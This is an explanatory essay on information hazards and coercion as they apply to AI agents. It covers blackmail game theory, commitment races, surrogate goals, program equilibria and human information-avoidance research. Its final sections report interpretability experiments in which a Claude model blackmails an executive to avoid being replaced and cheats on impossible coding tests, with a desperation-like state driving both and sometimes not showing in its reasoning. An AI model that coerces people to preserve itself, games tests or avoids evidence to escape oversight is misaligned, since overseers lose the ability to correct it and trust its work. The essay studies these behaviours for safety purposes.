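An AI that feels no fear can still be blackmailed. The victim in the game gives up 6 to avoid losing 10, which doesn't require fear. Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay could face the same choice. Suppose someone can destroy its records of 10 million grains, and demands computing time that the AI could use to count 6 million. If the AI can't replace the records with less computing time than that, and it believes the threat, handing over the computing time serves its goal better than refusing.

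Such an agent would also have reasons to give in to other threats. Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal about the future has a reason to stay in existence so that it can work towards the goal, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, and a reason to prevent changes to the goal. Deleting one copy might matter little to a program that can duplicate itself, but a threat to retrain every copy would be more serious.

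Distress affects how much a blackmailer can demand. Suppose a human victim would pay up to 10 to prevent exposure, 7 to avoid shame and 3 to avoid losing business. Someone who felt no shame would refuse to pay 6 but would still pay 2, leaving the blackmailer a profit of 1 after expenses of 1. Nobody can threaten an agent with suffering if it feels no distress, but they can still threaten whatever else it values. An agent would be immune to threats only if it valued nothing that anyone else could affect.

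Feelings can also protect people. A man known to fly into a rage at any threat, and to prefer ruin to giving in, is a poor target for coercion. Schelling observes that a careless or even self-destructive attitude to injury can be a strategic advantage, and that being "inalienably and manifestly rational" isn't always an advantage in a conflict. A calm AI that weighs every demand on its merits might therefore be easier to coerce than an angry person, unless it had some other way to commit itself to refusing.

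Most AI systems act on someone else's behalf, and an opponent can threaten that person. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine that Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless it leaves the local market. If the agent is built to protect Bob's interests, the threat gives it a reason to comply, even if it has no interests of its own. How real language models respond to threats has to be tested by experiment.

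### When attacking the holder pays

Knowledge can also make someone want to silence the holder. Suppose an attacker would lose L if a secret came out. If he leaves the holder alone, he thinks there is a probability p that it will. If he attacks, there is still a probability q that it will, because others know it or because the attack draws attention. The attack itself costs him c. Attacking pays if

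(p − q) × L > c.

With L = 100, p = 0.3, q = 0.1 and c = 15, an attack saves the attacker 20 and costs him 15, so the holder is in danger. If the holder convinced him that p was 0.2, the attack would save him only 10, which is less than it costs. A second witness who raised q to 0.2 would protect the holder equally well.

The condition doesn't depend on the holder's feelings or mistakes, so this hazard also applies to any AI that would do worse by its goals if someone attacked it. For software, backups that also contain the secret raise q, which makes attacking a single copy less useful. But an attacker would probably be punished less for destroying a program than for murder, which may make an attack more attractive. Proving that the secret has been deleted could remove the motive for an attack.

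Since p is the attacker's estimate, he is as dangerous to someone he wrongly suspects as to a real witness, and he is no danger to someone who knows the secret without his suspecting it. An attacker may also want to extract the information, in which case he weighs the effort and risk against the value of the information multiplied by his chance of getting it.

Bostrom's knowing-too-much hazard is broader than either case, because it includes people who are disliked for what they know. The Khmer Rouge planned to exterminate Cambodia's entire intellectual class. In early modern Europe, women thought to know about birth control may have been more likely to be accused of witchcraft. An AI equivalent might be a developer withdrawing a model because the model knows how to make a dangerous virus, even if it would never have told anyone.

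### Knowledge that ruins a bargain

Information can also hurt the people who have it when nobody means to harm them. Suppose rain will fall on one of two farms, each equally likely. The farmer who gets rain will end up with 2 units and the other with 0. Each farmer values x units at √x, so the first unit is worth more than the second. If they agree beforehand to share, each is sure to get 1 unit, which they value at 1.

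But if a perfect forecast arrives before they can sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer's expected utility is then only 0.5 × √2 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.71. That equals the utility of a guaranteed income of 0.5, so the free forecast has cost each farmer the equivalent of half their income. It would have done no damage if they had signed first. Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1971, and economists call it the Hirshleifer effect. Bostrom's catalogue includes it under "unveiling hazard", the risk that information destroys a market or policy that depends on shared ignorance.

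The forecast harms the farmers only if they are averse to risk, which doesn't require them to be anxious about it. If each valued 2 exactly twice as much as 1, they would expect 1 with or without the agreement, and the forecast would do no harm. A machine can be risk-averse in this sense too if, for example, one unit of electricity keeps a server running and a second only makes it slightly faster. An idealized agent can have goals of this kind, so the Hirshleifer effect also applies to it.

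If only one farmer sees the forecast, the result depends on whether the other knows he has seen it. A farmer who looks in secret shares only when he is going to get nothing, so he averages about 1.21 and his unsuspecting neighbour averages 0.5. But if she knows he has looked, she will realise that he wants to share only when she is going to be the lucky one. She will refuse, and both will average 0.71 again. Owners of good used cars have a similar problem. Buyers know that sellers know more about the cars, so they suspect every car and offer too little for the good ones.

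Bostrom's other example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better in a single round whatever the other player does, but a player who expects to meet the other again may cooperate so that the other will cooperate next time.

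Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fail if both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. They end up with 10 each, when cooperating throughout would have given them 30 each. This happens only if both follow the argument all the way and expect the other to do so, which makes idealized agents more vulnerable to it than people who reason less carefully.

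### Programs that can read each other

People have few good ways to prove what they will do. Schelling finds it remarkable that neither persons nor nations have a simple, universal way to bind themselves. A software agent might be able to prove what it will do, because another party could read its code, or run a copy and watch what it does. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its earlier commitments one of its final goals and let others verify that it has this goal.

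Readable code could badly hurt an agent that can't make commitments. In the blackmail game, a blackmailer with a copy of the victim could test demands on it until he found the largest one it would pay, which would be just under 10 instead of 6. Readable code helps an agent that can commit to refusing, because the blackmailer would see the copy refuse every demand and so would send none.

Reading a program's code can also spoil threats that depend on doubt. A nuclear power's threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute is hardly credible, but it can threaten to create a crisis that might get out of hand. Bostrom notes that such a threat loses its force if it becomes clear how the main actors would behave in the crisis. If one of them is a program, its code might show how it would behave.

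In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code before it chooses. The result is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains two programs that can reach such an equilibrium.

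CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. If a player replaces one copy with a different program, the other copy defects, and that player can get at most 1. However, CliqueBot also defects against a program that differs from it only in the name of one variable.

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no program can exploit it.

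Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. The reason is related to Löb's theorem in logic. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, it can prove the claim. A proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy would lead it to cooperate, so the condition holds.

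DupocBot keeps its commitment even after it finds out what its opponent will do. In the game of chicken, a driver who can see the other car can still swerve, and his opponent knows it. DupocBot's response is fixed in code that its opponent can read, so learning the opponent's move doesn't let it back out.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that full access to the other side's code is a strong assumption. Often an agent can only send questions to another system, or knows only which company built it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments with partial information, more transparency allowed more cooperation. A language model is harder to inspect than a short program, because nobody can understand it just by reading its weights.

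Language models can already predict fairly well what a short program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time on code with comments removed and revealing class names replaced, and 84% of the time on code with every name scrambled. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

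*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately. These interpretations fall well short of proof, but they may be enough for deterrence. Suppose a blackmailer's model classifies a victim's program as one that never pays, and such classifications are right 88% of the time. A blackmail letter costs him 1 to send and brings in 6 if the victim pays. He can expect at most 0.12 × 6 = 0.72 from the letter, so he doesn't send it.

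### Races to commit first

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each able to make a binding final offer by signing it. If their letters cross in the post, they may be bound to incompatible offers. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an AI version in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done.

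Looking at the other side's demand before committing can hurt a player in this game. If B always looks first, A can demand 99% and leave B to choose between 1% and a fight. But if A knows that B will demand 60% without looking, A does best to take the remaining 40%. Schelling notes the advantage of being known to be unreachable. If both sides refuse to look, however, each hoping the other will avoid a fight, they may end up in one.

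An AI that understood its rival well enough to predict it might learn about the rival's commitment just by thinking. It might then want to commit before it had thought much about the rival, and so lock in a badly chosen demand. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's bad behaviour. If A demands 99%, such an agent takes the remaining 1%. If the agent were known to resent such demands and refuse them, A would have a reason not to make one.

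*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed, which is a form of strategic ignorance. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made the narrower claim that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method might still stop the overlap from leading to disaster.

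Conditional commitments could also help. An agent might commit to demanding 60% unless the other side had made the same commitment, in which case both would accept 50%. A waiting period before commitments became binding would give the two sides time to discover a clash, though they might then compete to decide last. This is all theory so far. It isn't clear whether advanced AI systems could bind themselves this firmly, or would be foolish enough to do so too early.

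### Threats against a decoy

When a threat fails, the damage depends on what the threatener does next. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threats will target that goal instead of something that matters. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann compares the extra goal to a "honeypot".

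In the example of Bob's business, Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on hostile advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it would cost her the same, and she is just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

In the blackmail game, suppose the victim pays 80% of the time and the blackmailer carries out his threat the other 20%. The victim loses 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 on average. If a harmless threat replaces exposure, the victim loses 4.8 and the blackmailer still makes 3.8. He is no worse off, so he has no reason to resist the change, whereas a policy of never paying would cost him his income.

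The victim still pays most of the time. If burning money is legal and publishing stolen documents isn't, harmless threats may also become more common, and an increase of about 42% would cancel the victim's gain. The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the decoy. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that each side may have private information about how attractive the threats are. If Alice would secretly enjoy seeing the advertisements run, she has no reason to switch.

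Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, and a three-step method with a separate prompt for each step came close. The model first decides whether a threat is aimed at the surrogate goal. If it is, the model translates it into the ordinary threat, then responds to the translation alone.

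They kept the steps separate partly because a model told that the threat was harmless might be less likely to give in. The model that makes the decision therefore isn't told that the real threat is only to burn money. This ignorance is strategic and doesn't depend on emotion.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where the model could prevent money from being burned but nobody had made a threat, the method changed behaviour by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old when the paper appeared. They could only give in or refuse, and no real opponent chose which threat to make, so the experiment didn't test whether threateners would switch to the decoy.

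### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on the discussion forum LessWrong that seemed dangerous merely to understand. A powerful future AI that wanted to have existed sooner might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped build it, because the prospect of punishment would have motivated them. People who had never thought of this would be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. Readers nicknamed the argument "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

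The argument depends on which decision theory the AI follows. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make its creation happen sooner, so an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares only about existing sooner has no reason to punish anyone. Under some other theories, an agent chooses between whole policies, and a policy of punishing might lead to its earlier creation if people in the past could predict the policy and respond. Those people would have to play the part of the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

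But nobody today can read the code of an AI that doesn't exist. The AI's actual policy therefore can't affect whether people help, so the AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. People can also refuse to give in to such threats, like the victim who never pays. And an AI that punishes the people who did help is just as easy to imagine.

Some readers reported anxiety and nightmares after reading the argument. This was a psychological reaction hazard, which didn't depend on whether the argument was sound. A reader who saw the flaws and couldn't feel distress wouldn't be harmed by knowing the argument. The decision-theoretic danger would arise only for a reader who could predict the threatener in detail and was likely to give in. Two programs with access to each other's code come much closer to that situation than a person imagining a future machine.

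## What experiments with people show about avoiding information

Some readers of Roko's post had nightmares, while others saw only a weak argument. Outside experiments, it's hard to tell why knowing something hurts one person and not another, because fear, guilt and weak willpower often occur together. Experimenters can change one of these at a time. Once they isolate a cause in people, other researchers can look for it in AI systems.

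Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review much of this research in *Information Avoidance* (2017). They count someone as actively avoiding information only if she knows it is available and would turn it down even if it were free, which excludes a patient who skips a test only because it is expensive. They divide the reasons for avoidance into hedonic ones, where knowing would feel bad, and strategic ones, where knowing would change what the person or someone else does next.

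Avoidance shows that people expect knowledge to hurt them, and they may be wrong. People also seek out information they can't use. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, participants paid to learn a fact even though it couldn't change which choice was best. A newer review, also called *Information avoidance* (2024), objects to the habit of blaming people who avoid information, since avoiding it often benefits them.

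### Dread of bad news

Huntington's disease is a hereditary brain disorder that reduces healthy life expectancy to about 50. A cheap and accurate test can show whether people at risk carry the mutation, long before symptoms appear. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied how people at risk decide whether to take the test. According to CNN (2016), the study's sample was about 1,000 Americans, and 7–10% of people who know they are at risk get tested.

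According to NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), a summary of the study, people who hadn't taken the test put their chance of having the disease far below the true probability. They also made decisions about matters such as retirement as if they didn't have it, while people who knew they had it decided differently. Someone planning realistically for a 50% risk should have made choices somewhere between those of the two groups. Oster and colleagues conclude that people avoid the test to protect a comforting belief.

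These people chose whether to take the test, so their optimism could have other causes. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* describes one possible cause, which is that the disease can make people less aware of their own symptoms. A carrier in the early stages might therefore underrate her risk without wanting to.

Ganguly and Tasoff came closer to isolating dread by testing whether people would pay to avoid a medical result. They offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses, HSV-1 and the sexually transmitted HSV-2, which most participants considered more serious. For HSV-1, 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result, and for HSV-2, 16% did. People who pay to avoid a result aren't just saving money or effort, and about three times as many paid when the potential news was worse. Still, at least 84% weren't willing to pay.

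When people can avoid information without giving anything up, they often do so for reasons other than fear. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result. Only 23% of that group, or about 4% of everyone who took the test, said they were afraid of the result. Others may have been afraid without admitting it.

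*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined the research on avoiding medical information. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* gives the main results, from 92 studies with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. Avoidance rates were 41% for Alzheimer's disease, 40% for Huntington's, 32% for HIV, 29% for cancer and 24% for diabetes. The figure for Huntington's is much lower than the 90% or more who haven't taken the test, partly because it includes what people said they would do.

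Avoidance was highest for the diseases that doctors can do least about. Yaniv, Benador and Sagi found the same when they asked people about tests that differed in accuracy, in how common the disease was, and in whether it was treatable. Only treatability made a clear difference, with 80–93% wanting the test if the disease was treatable and 33–47% if it wasn't. But this isn't good evidence of dread, because an agent with no feelings would also make less effort to get a result it couldn't act on.

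Looking at information can be unpleasant even when there is nothing left to learn. Sicherman and colleagues found that people logged in to their retirement accounts more often after the market had risen. The pattern was even stronger for repeat logins at weekends, when the market is closed and the balance can't have changed. These investors already had the information, so they were choosing what to pay attention to.

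Bad news may not do lasting harm. Smith and colleagues followed patients whose bowel surgery had left them with an external bag, permanently for some and potentially reversibly for others. Over six months, the permanent group became happier, until they were about as satisfied with life as the general population, while the patients who could still hope for a reversal became more miserable.

Wiggins and colleagues reported something similar for Huntington's disease in 1992. A year after people came forward for testing, those who received bad news were less depressed than those whose risk remained unclear. But people who avoid the test altogether might react worse to bad news.

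### Not knowing as an excuse

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, isolated a different motive. In their game, one player, the "dictator", chooses between $6 and $5 for himself. The effect on his partner depends on which of two versions they are playing.

| | Partner gets, version 1 | Partner gets, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator takes $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Dictator takes $5 | $5 | $1 |

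The dictator can click a button to find out, privately and for free, which version it is. In the original experiment, 44% of dictators chose without clicking.

A dictator who cares about his partner should click to see which version he is playing. Suppose he values each dollar his partner gets at 50 cents and the two versions are equally likely. Taking $6 without clicking is then worth $7.50 to him on average. If he clicks, he can take $5 in version 1 and $6 in version 2, which is worth $8 on average. A dictator who cares only about his own money gets $6 whether or not he clicks, so he has no reason to pay for ignorance.

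But suppose a selfish dictator would feel guilty if he knowingly left his partner with $1, and that the guilt would be as bad as losing $2. If he learned that he was in version 1, he would take the $5 to avoid the guilt. He would therefore earn $5.50 on average if he looked, compared with $6 if he didn't. The guilt depends on what he knew when he chose, since in version 1 his partner also gets $1 if he takes the $6 without looking.

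Later studies have found the same effect. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When people could avoid the information, 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and her co-author Margarita Leib write that 39% of choices were altruistic when people could avoid the information, compared with 55% when everyone received it.

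The drop can't come from people who would be selfish anyway, because they would take the $6 in both settings. It could come from fair-minded people who overlooked the button. Vu and Leib reply that people who clicked were seven points more altruistic than people who were given the information, which wouldn't happen if clicking were random. But a mixture of inattentive people and selfish people who saw no point in clicking could produce both the drop and the seven-point difference.

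Grossman and van der Weele, whose work Golman and colleagues describe, provide better evidence. They found that more people clicked to see the answer after making their decision than before it. The click took the same effort, but the answer could no longer oblige them to choose differently. Some of those who had stayed ignorant and chosen selfishly were also willing to pay to remain ignorant.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports ignorance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 of the studies behind the meta-analysis, with 45% overall. Rates fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to know, and further when they saw the information by default. Small changes in wording changed the results substantially in pilot studies, and some experiments, including ones in Norway, did not find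 the effect. Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance.

Ignorance can protect people's self-image. In experiments by Bartling, Engl and Weber, it could also reduce the blame people received from others. An AI agent would have a similar incentive to avoid information, even if it felt no guilt, if its overseers punished it only for violations it committed knowingly. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* tests whether AI models avoid evidence that would create duties for them.

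### Knowledge that tempts or discourages

Woolley and Risen asked people if they would want to know how many calories a slice of cake contained before deciding whether to order it, and 62.7% said no. They then showed everyone a number. People shown higher numbers were less inclined to order the cake, whether or not they had wanted to know. The information was therefore useful to anyone trying to eat less, and avoiding it made it easier to give in to temptation.

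A second experiment by the same researchers comes closer to the temptation hazard in Bostrom's catalogue. Museum visitors could bet on a student's grade at no cost, and could first find out how much they would win, up to $25. The share who chose not to know was 42.9% when the bet was that the student would do well and 57.8% when it was that the student would do badly. Those who avoided the information in the second case apparently didn't want a large prize to tempt them into a bet they found distasteful, but only the difference of about 15 points can be attributed to that distaste.

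Knowledge can also reduce motivation. Goulas and Megalokonomou studied Greek students who took a national exam twice. For a time, students saw how their first results compared with those of their peers before they took the exam again, but later students didn't. Compared with the later students, those who learned that they were behind did 0.3 standard deviations worse in the second exam, while those who learned that they were ahead did 0.2 better.

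Rogers and Feller found a similar effect in an online course where students marked three randomly assigned essays by their classmates. Of the students who got essays of average quality, 68% completed the course, compared with 45% of those who got excellent ones. The course didn't grade students against each other, so the excellent essays hadn't made it harder to pass.

Some people seem to anticipate such effects. Huck, Szech and Wenner gave participants a tedious task that paid either €1 or €0.10 per unit, and 31.6% chose not to find out their rate until afterwards. These participants worked as hard as people who knew they were on the high rate, and harder than people who knew they were on the low one. It is less clear that ignorance benefited them, since those who turned out to be on the low rate had worked hard for very little, and slowing down after learning that the pay is bad may be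 sensible.

### Facts that people can't set aside

Good's theorem assumes that an agent can ignore a useless fact without being worse off. Courts assume something similar when they tell jurors to disregard evidence. In 1997 Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave mock jurors a weak murder case, and 24% voted to convict. When the case included a wiretap recording of an incriminating remark, 79% did. When the judge told jurors to disregard the recording because the police had obtained it illegally, 55% still voted to convict, compared with 24% when the judge's reason was that the recording was barely audible.

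These jurors could set aside evidence they thought unreliable, but many wouldn't or couldn't do so when they thought it was true. The experiment was small, but in 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies and found that inadmissible evidence generally does affect verdicts despite instructions to ignore it, though explaining the ruling can help. An ideal reasoner would also believe the recording, but unlike many of the jurors, it could still work out which verdict the other evidence supported and give that one.

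Keeping a thought out of mind is harder still. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they did. On average, they rang it more than once a minute. When later told to think of a white bear, they thought of it more than people who hadn't first tried to suppress it. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis also found this rebound after suppression ended, but they found that thoughts became more frequent during suppression only when people were also busy with another mental task.

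People also find it hard to ignore what they know when they predict what others will think. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to identify half of the songs, but the listeners identified 3 out of 120.

Economists call this the "curse of knowledge". In the related hindsight bias, people who know an outcome think it was more predictable than it was. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations for this bias. But when Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated a well-known curse-of-knowledge experiment, in which adults predicted where someone with a false belief would look for an object, they found a much smaller effect than the original study had.

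Golman and colleagues found little if any evidence that people avoid information to escape the curse of knowledge. In an experiment by Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, people even paid for information that distorted their judgement of others and lost them money. People don't anticipate this kind of harm, so researchers who looked only for avoidance would miss it.

### Willpower as a resource

Temptation would be a more bodily problem if resisting it used up a limited resource. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of radishes and freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Students who had to eat only radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for those allowed the biscuits. The researchers concluded that self-control draws on a resource that runs down, which is known as ego depletion. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues published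 a meta-analysis of 198 tests of this idea and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations.

Much of that evidence came from small studies, and positive results were more likely to be published. In 2016, 23 laboratories followed one fixed plan with 2,141 participants and found an effect size of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. A second project, led by Kathleen Vohs, one of the theory's supporters, found 0.06 in 2021 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Another multi-laboratory study found about 0.1. People do get tired, but these results give little support to the idea that a few minutes of self-control seriously weakens the next attempt.

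Present bias has better support. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked people to divide tedious work between two dates. When the earlier date arrived, people assigned it about 9% less work than they had planned. The effect was much weaker with money, perhaps because people don't spend a payment the moment they receive it.

In 2021, Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined 81 estimates of β, the weight people give to later outcomes relative to immediate ones. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, and 0.87 after correction for selective publication.

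At 0.87, the person in the earlier example, who is tempted by a pleasure worth 6, would abstain whether or not she looked. Knowing the cost would lead her into a mistake only if the cost was between 6 and about 6.9. At 0.66, that range extends to about 9.1. So for an average person, knowledge is a temptation hazard mainly when the pleasure and the cost are fairly close. For people with much stronger present bias, it is a hazard over a wider range of costs.

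### Avoidance without a psychological cause

People may also have sound practical reasons to decline a genetic test. In the United States, federal law bars health insurers from using the results to set premiums, but the ban doesn't apply to life insurance. Suppose life insurance costs 10 for someone with an untested 50% risk and 30 for a known carrier, and a good result brings no discount. Taking the test then raises the expected premium by 10, to 20. Even an agent that couldn't feel dread would decline the test unless knowing the result was worth more than 10 to it for planning.

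Such an agent could buy the insurance first and take the test afterwards. Someone who dreads the result would still refuse the test, so whether people take it once they are insured helps to separate the motives. Fear of stigma, one of the strongest predictors of avoidance that Offer and colleagues found, is harder to classify. It may involve shame, but a person whose employer or neighbours would treat her worse has a reason to avoid the result even if she feels no shame.

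People also avoid information for strategic reasons. Poulsen and Roos found that players in a laboratory bargaining game chose not to see their opponent's demand so that the opponent would make them a more generous offer.

### From people to other minds

Experiments on people can show that a cause is enough to produce a harm in a human mind, but not that the harm requires a human mind, because all the participants were human. Golman and colleagues note that animals may also avoid information.

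A machine may behave as people do for a different reason. Nearly half of the dictators didn't click the button, and researchers still don't know how many of them wanted an excuse. A language model might not click it because the people in its training text tend not to, or because clicking takes an extra step. Researchers can use the same controls on a model that they used on people. They can offer the information after the decision instead of before it, charge for staying ignorant, or make the news worse without making it more useful.

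We also can't tell much about one person from an average, which matters for an emulation of a particular brain. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who avoided looking at their accounts after market falls in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008, although the market was very different. A faithful copy of one of those investors would probably do the same.

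## Experiments on distress-like states in language models

An investor who avoids checking her account after a market fall expects the figure to upset her. A language model may be unable to get upset, but bad news could still set off a state inside it that makes it do its task worse.

We can call such a state functional distress, because it has some of the causes and effects of distress in people. Researchers can test for it by examining a model's internals and changing what they find there. There is no accepted test in machines for felt distress, meaning the experience itself.

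### Finding an emotion inside a model

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. Researchers look for a direction, a pattern across those numbers that goes with a particular idea. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which average (5, 2) when the model reads about desperate people and (3, 2) across stories about all kinds of emotion. The difference, (2, 0), is the "desperate" direction. Researchers can then measure how strongly any new text activates it.

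Researchers can also steer the model by adding the pattern while it runs. If h is the model's activity, v the direction and c the dose, steering replaces h with h + c × v. The model reads the same text as before, so any change in its behaviour must come from the added pattern.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They recorded the model's activity as it read each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all emotions from the average for each emotion. Finally, they removed the patterns that explained half the variation in the model's activity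 on emotionally neutral text, because these were unlikely to have much to do with emotion.

The directions responded to passages expressing the matching emotion in documents that hadn't been used to calculate them. They responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user told the model how many milligrams of Tylenol he had taken for back pain, and only the number changed. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. In another test, the user felt great and wanted to take more. The "terrified" direction was more active if he had taken 8,000 mg than if he had taken 1,000 mg, although his message expressed no fear.

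Recognizing danger isn't in itself a harm, because a model has to do it to give good advice. The model also doesn't simply copy the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages, such as one from a cheerful user ignoring chest pains, that called for a reply in a different emotional tone. The emotion directions active at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those active just before the reply (0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match). The "loving" direction rose before every reply.

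The directions also influence what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering the model with the "blissful" direction while it read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

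### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes an experiment in which the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

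The "desperate" direction first became active as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, so at that point it represented someone else's desperation. Its activation rose again as the model worked out its own response, and spiked when the model noted that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive. It fell once the model returned to routine emails.

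Without steering, a language model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and that steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to 0%.

The model read the same emails each time, so the facts alone didn't determine whether it blackmailed someone. An agent that wanted to stay in operation could use blackmail calmly, but this model did so far more often in a state that resembled desperation. We would expect this if part of the harm came from a human-like reaction. It doesn't prove that ordinary desperation caused all of the original 22%, because the added calm may have been stronger than any the model would reach by itself.

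An email assistant that resorts to blackmail has failed at its job, whatever other goals it might have. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail. With strong steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, which was a failure by any standard because it also destroyed the model's own leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so unlike anger, something like nervousness seems to have held the model back.

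These runs used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

In a second experiment, the bad news was that the model was failing. Anthropic's researchers gave it programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow, and activation of the "desperate" direction rose after each failure. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, which allowed a shortcut that wouldn't work for other lists. Activation peaked when the model considered cheating this way and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests.

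Each failure also showed the model that honest work wouldn't pass, which might have been reason enough to cheat even without a distress-like state. But on equally impossible tasks, steering with "desperate" made cheating more common and steering with "calm" made it less common. The closest human parallel may be the Greek students who did worse in their second exam after learning that they were behind.

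The state didn't always show in the model's writing. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and its writing included outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating by the same amount, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone checking the text for signs of panic would have missed the state.

### Whether such states are emotions

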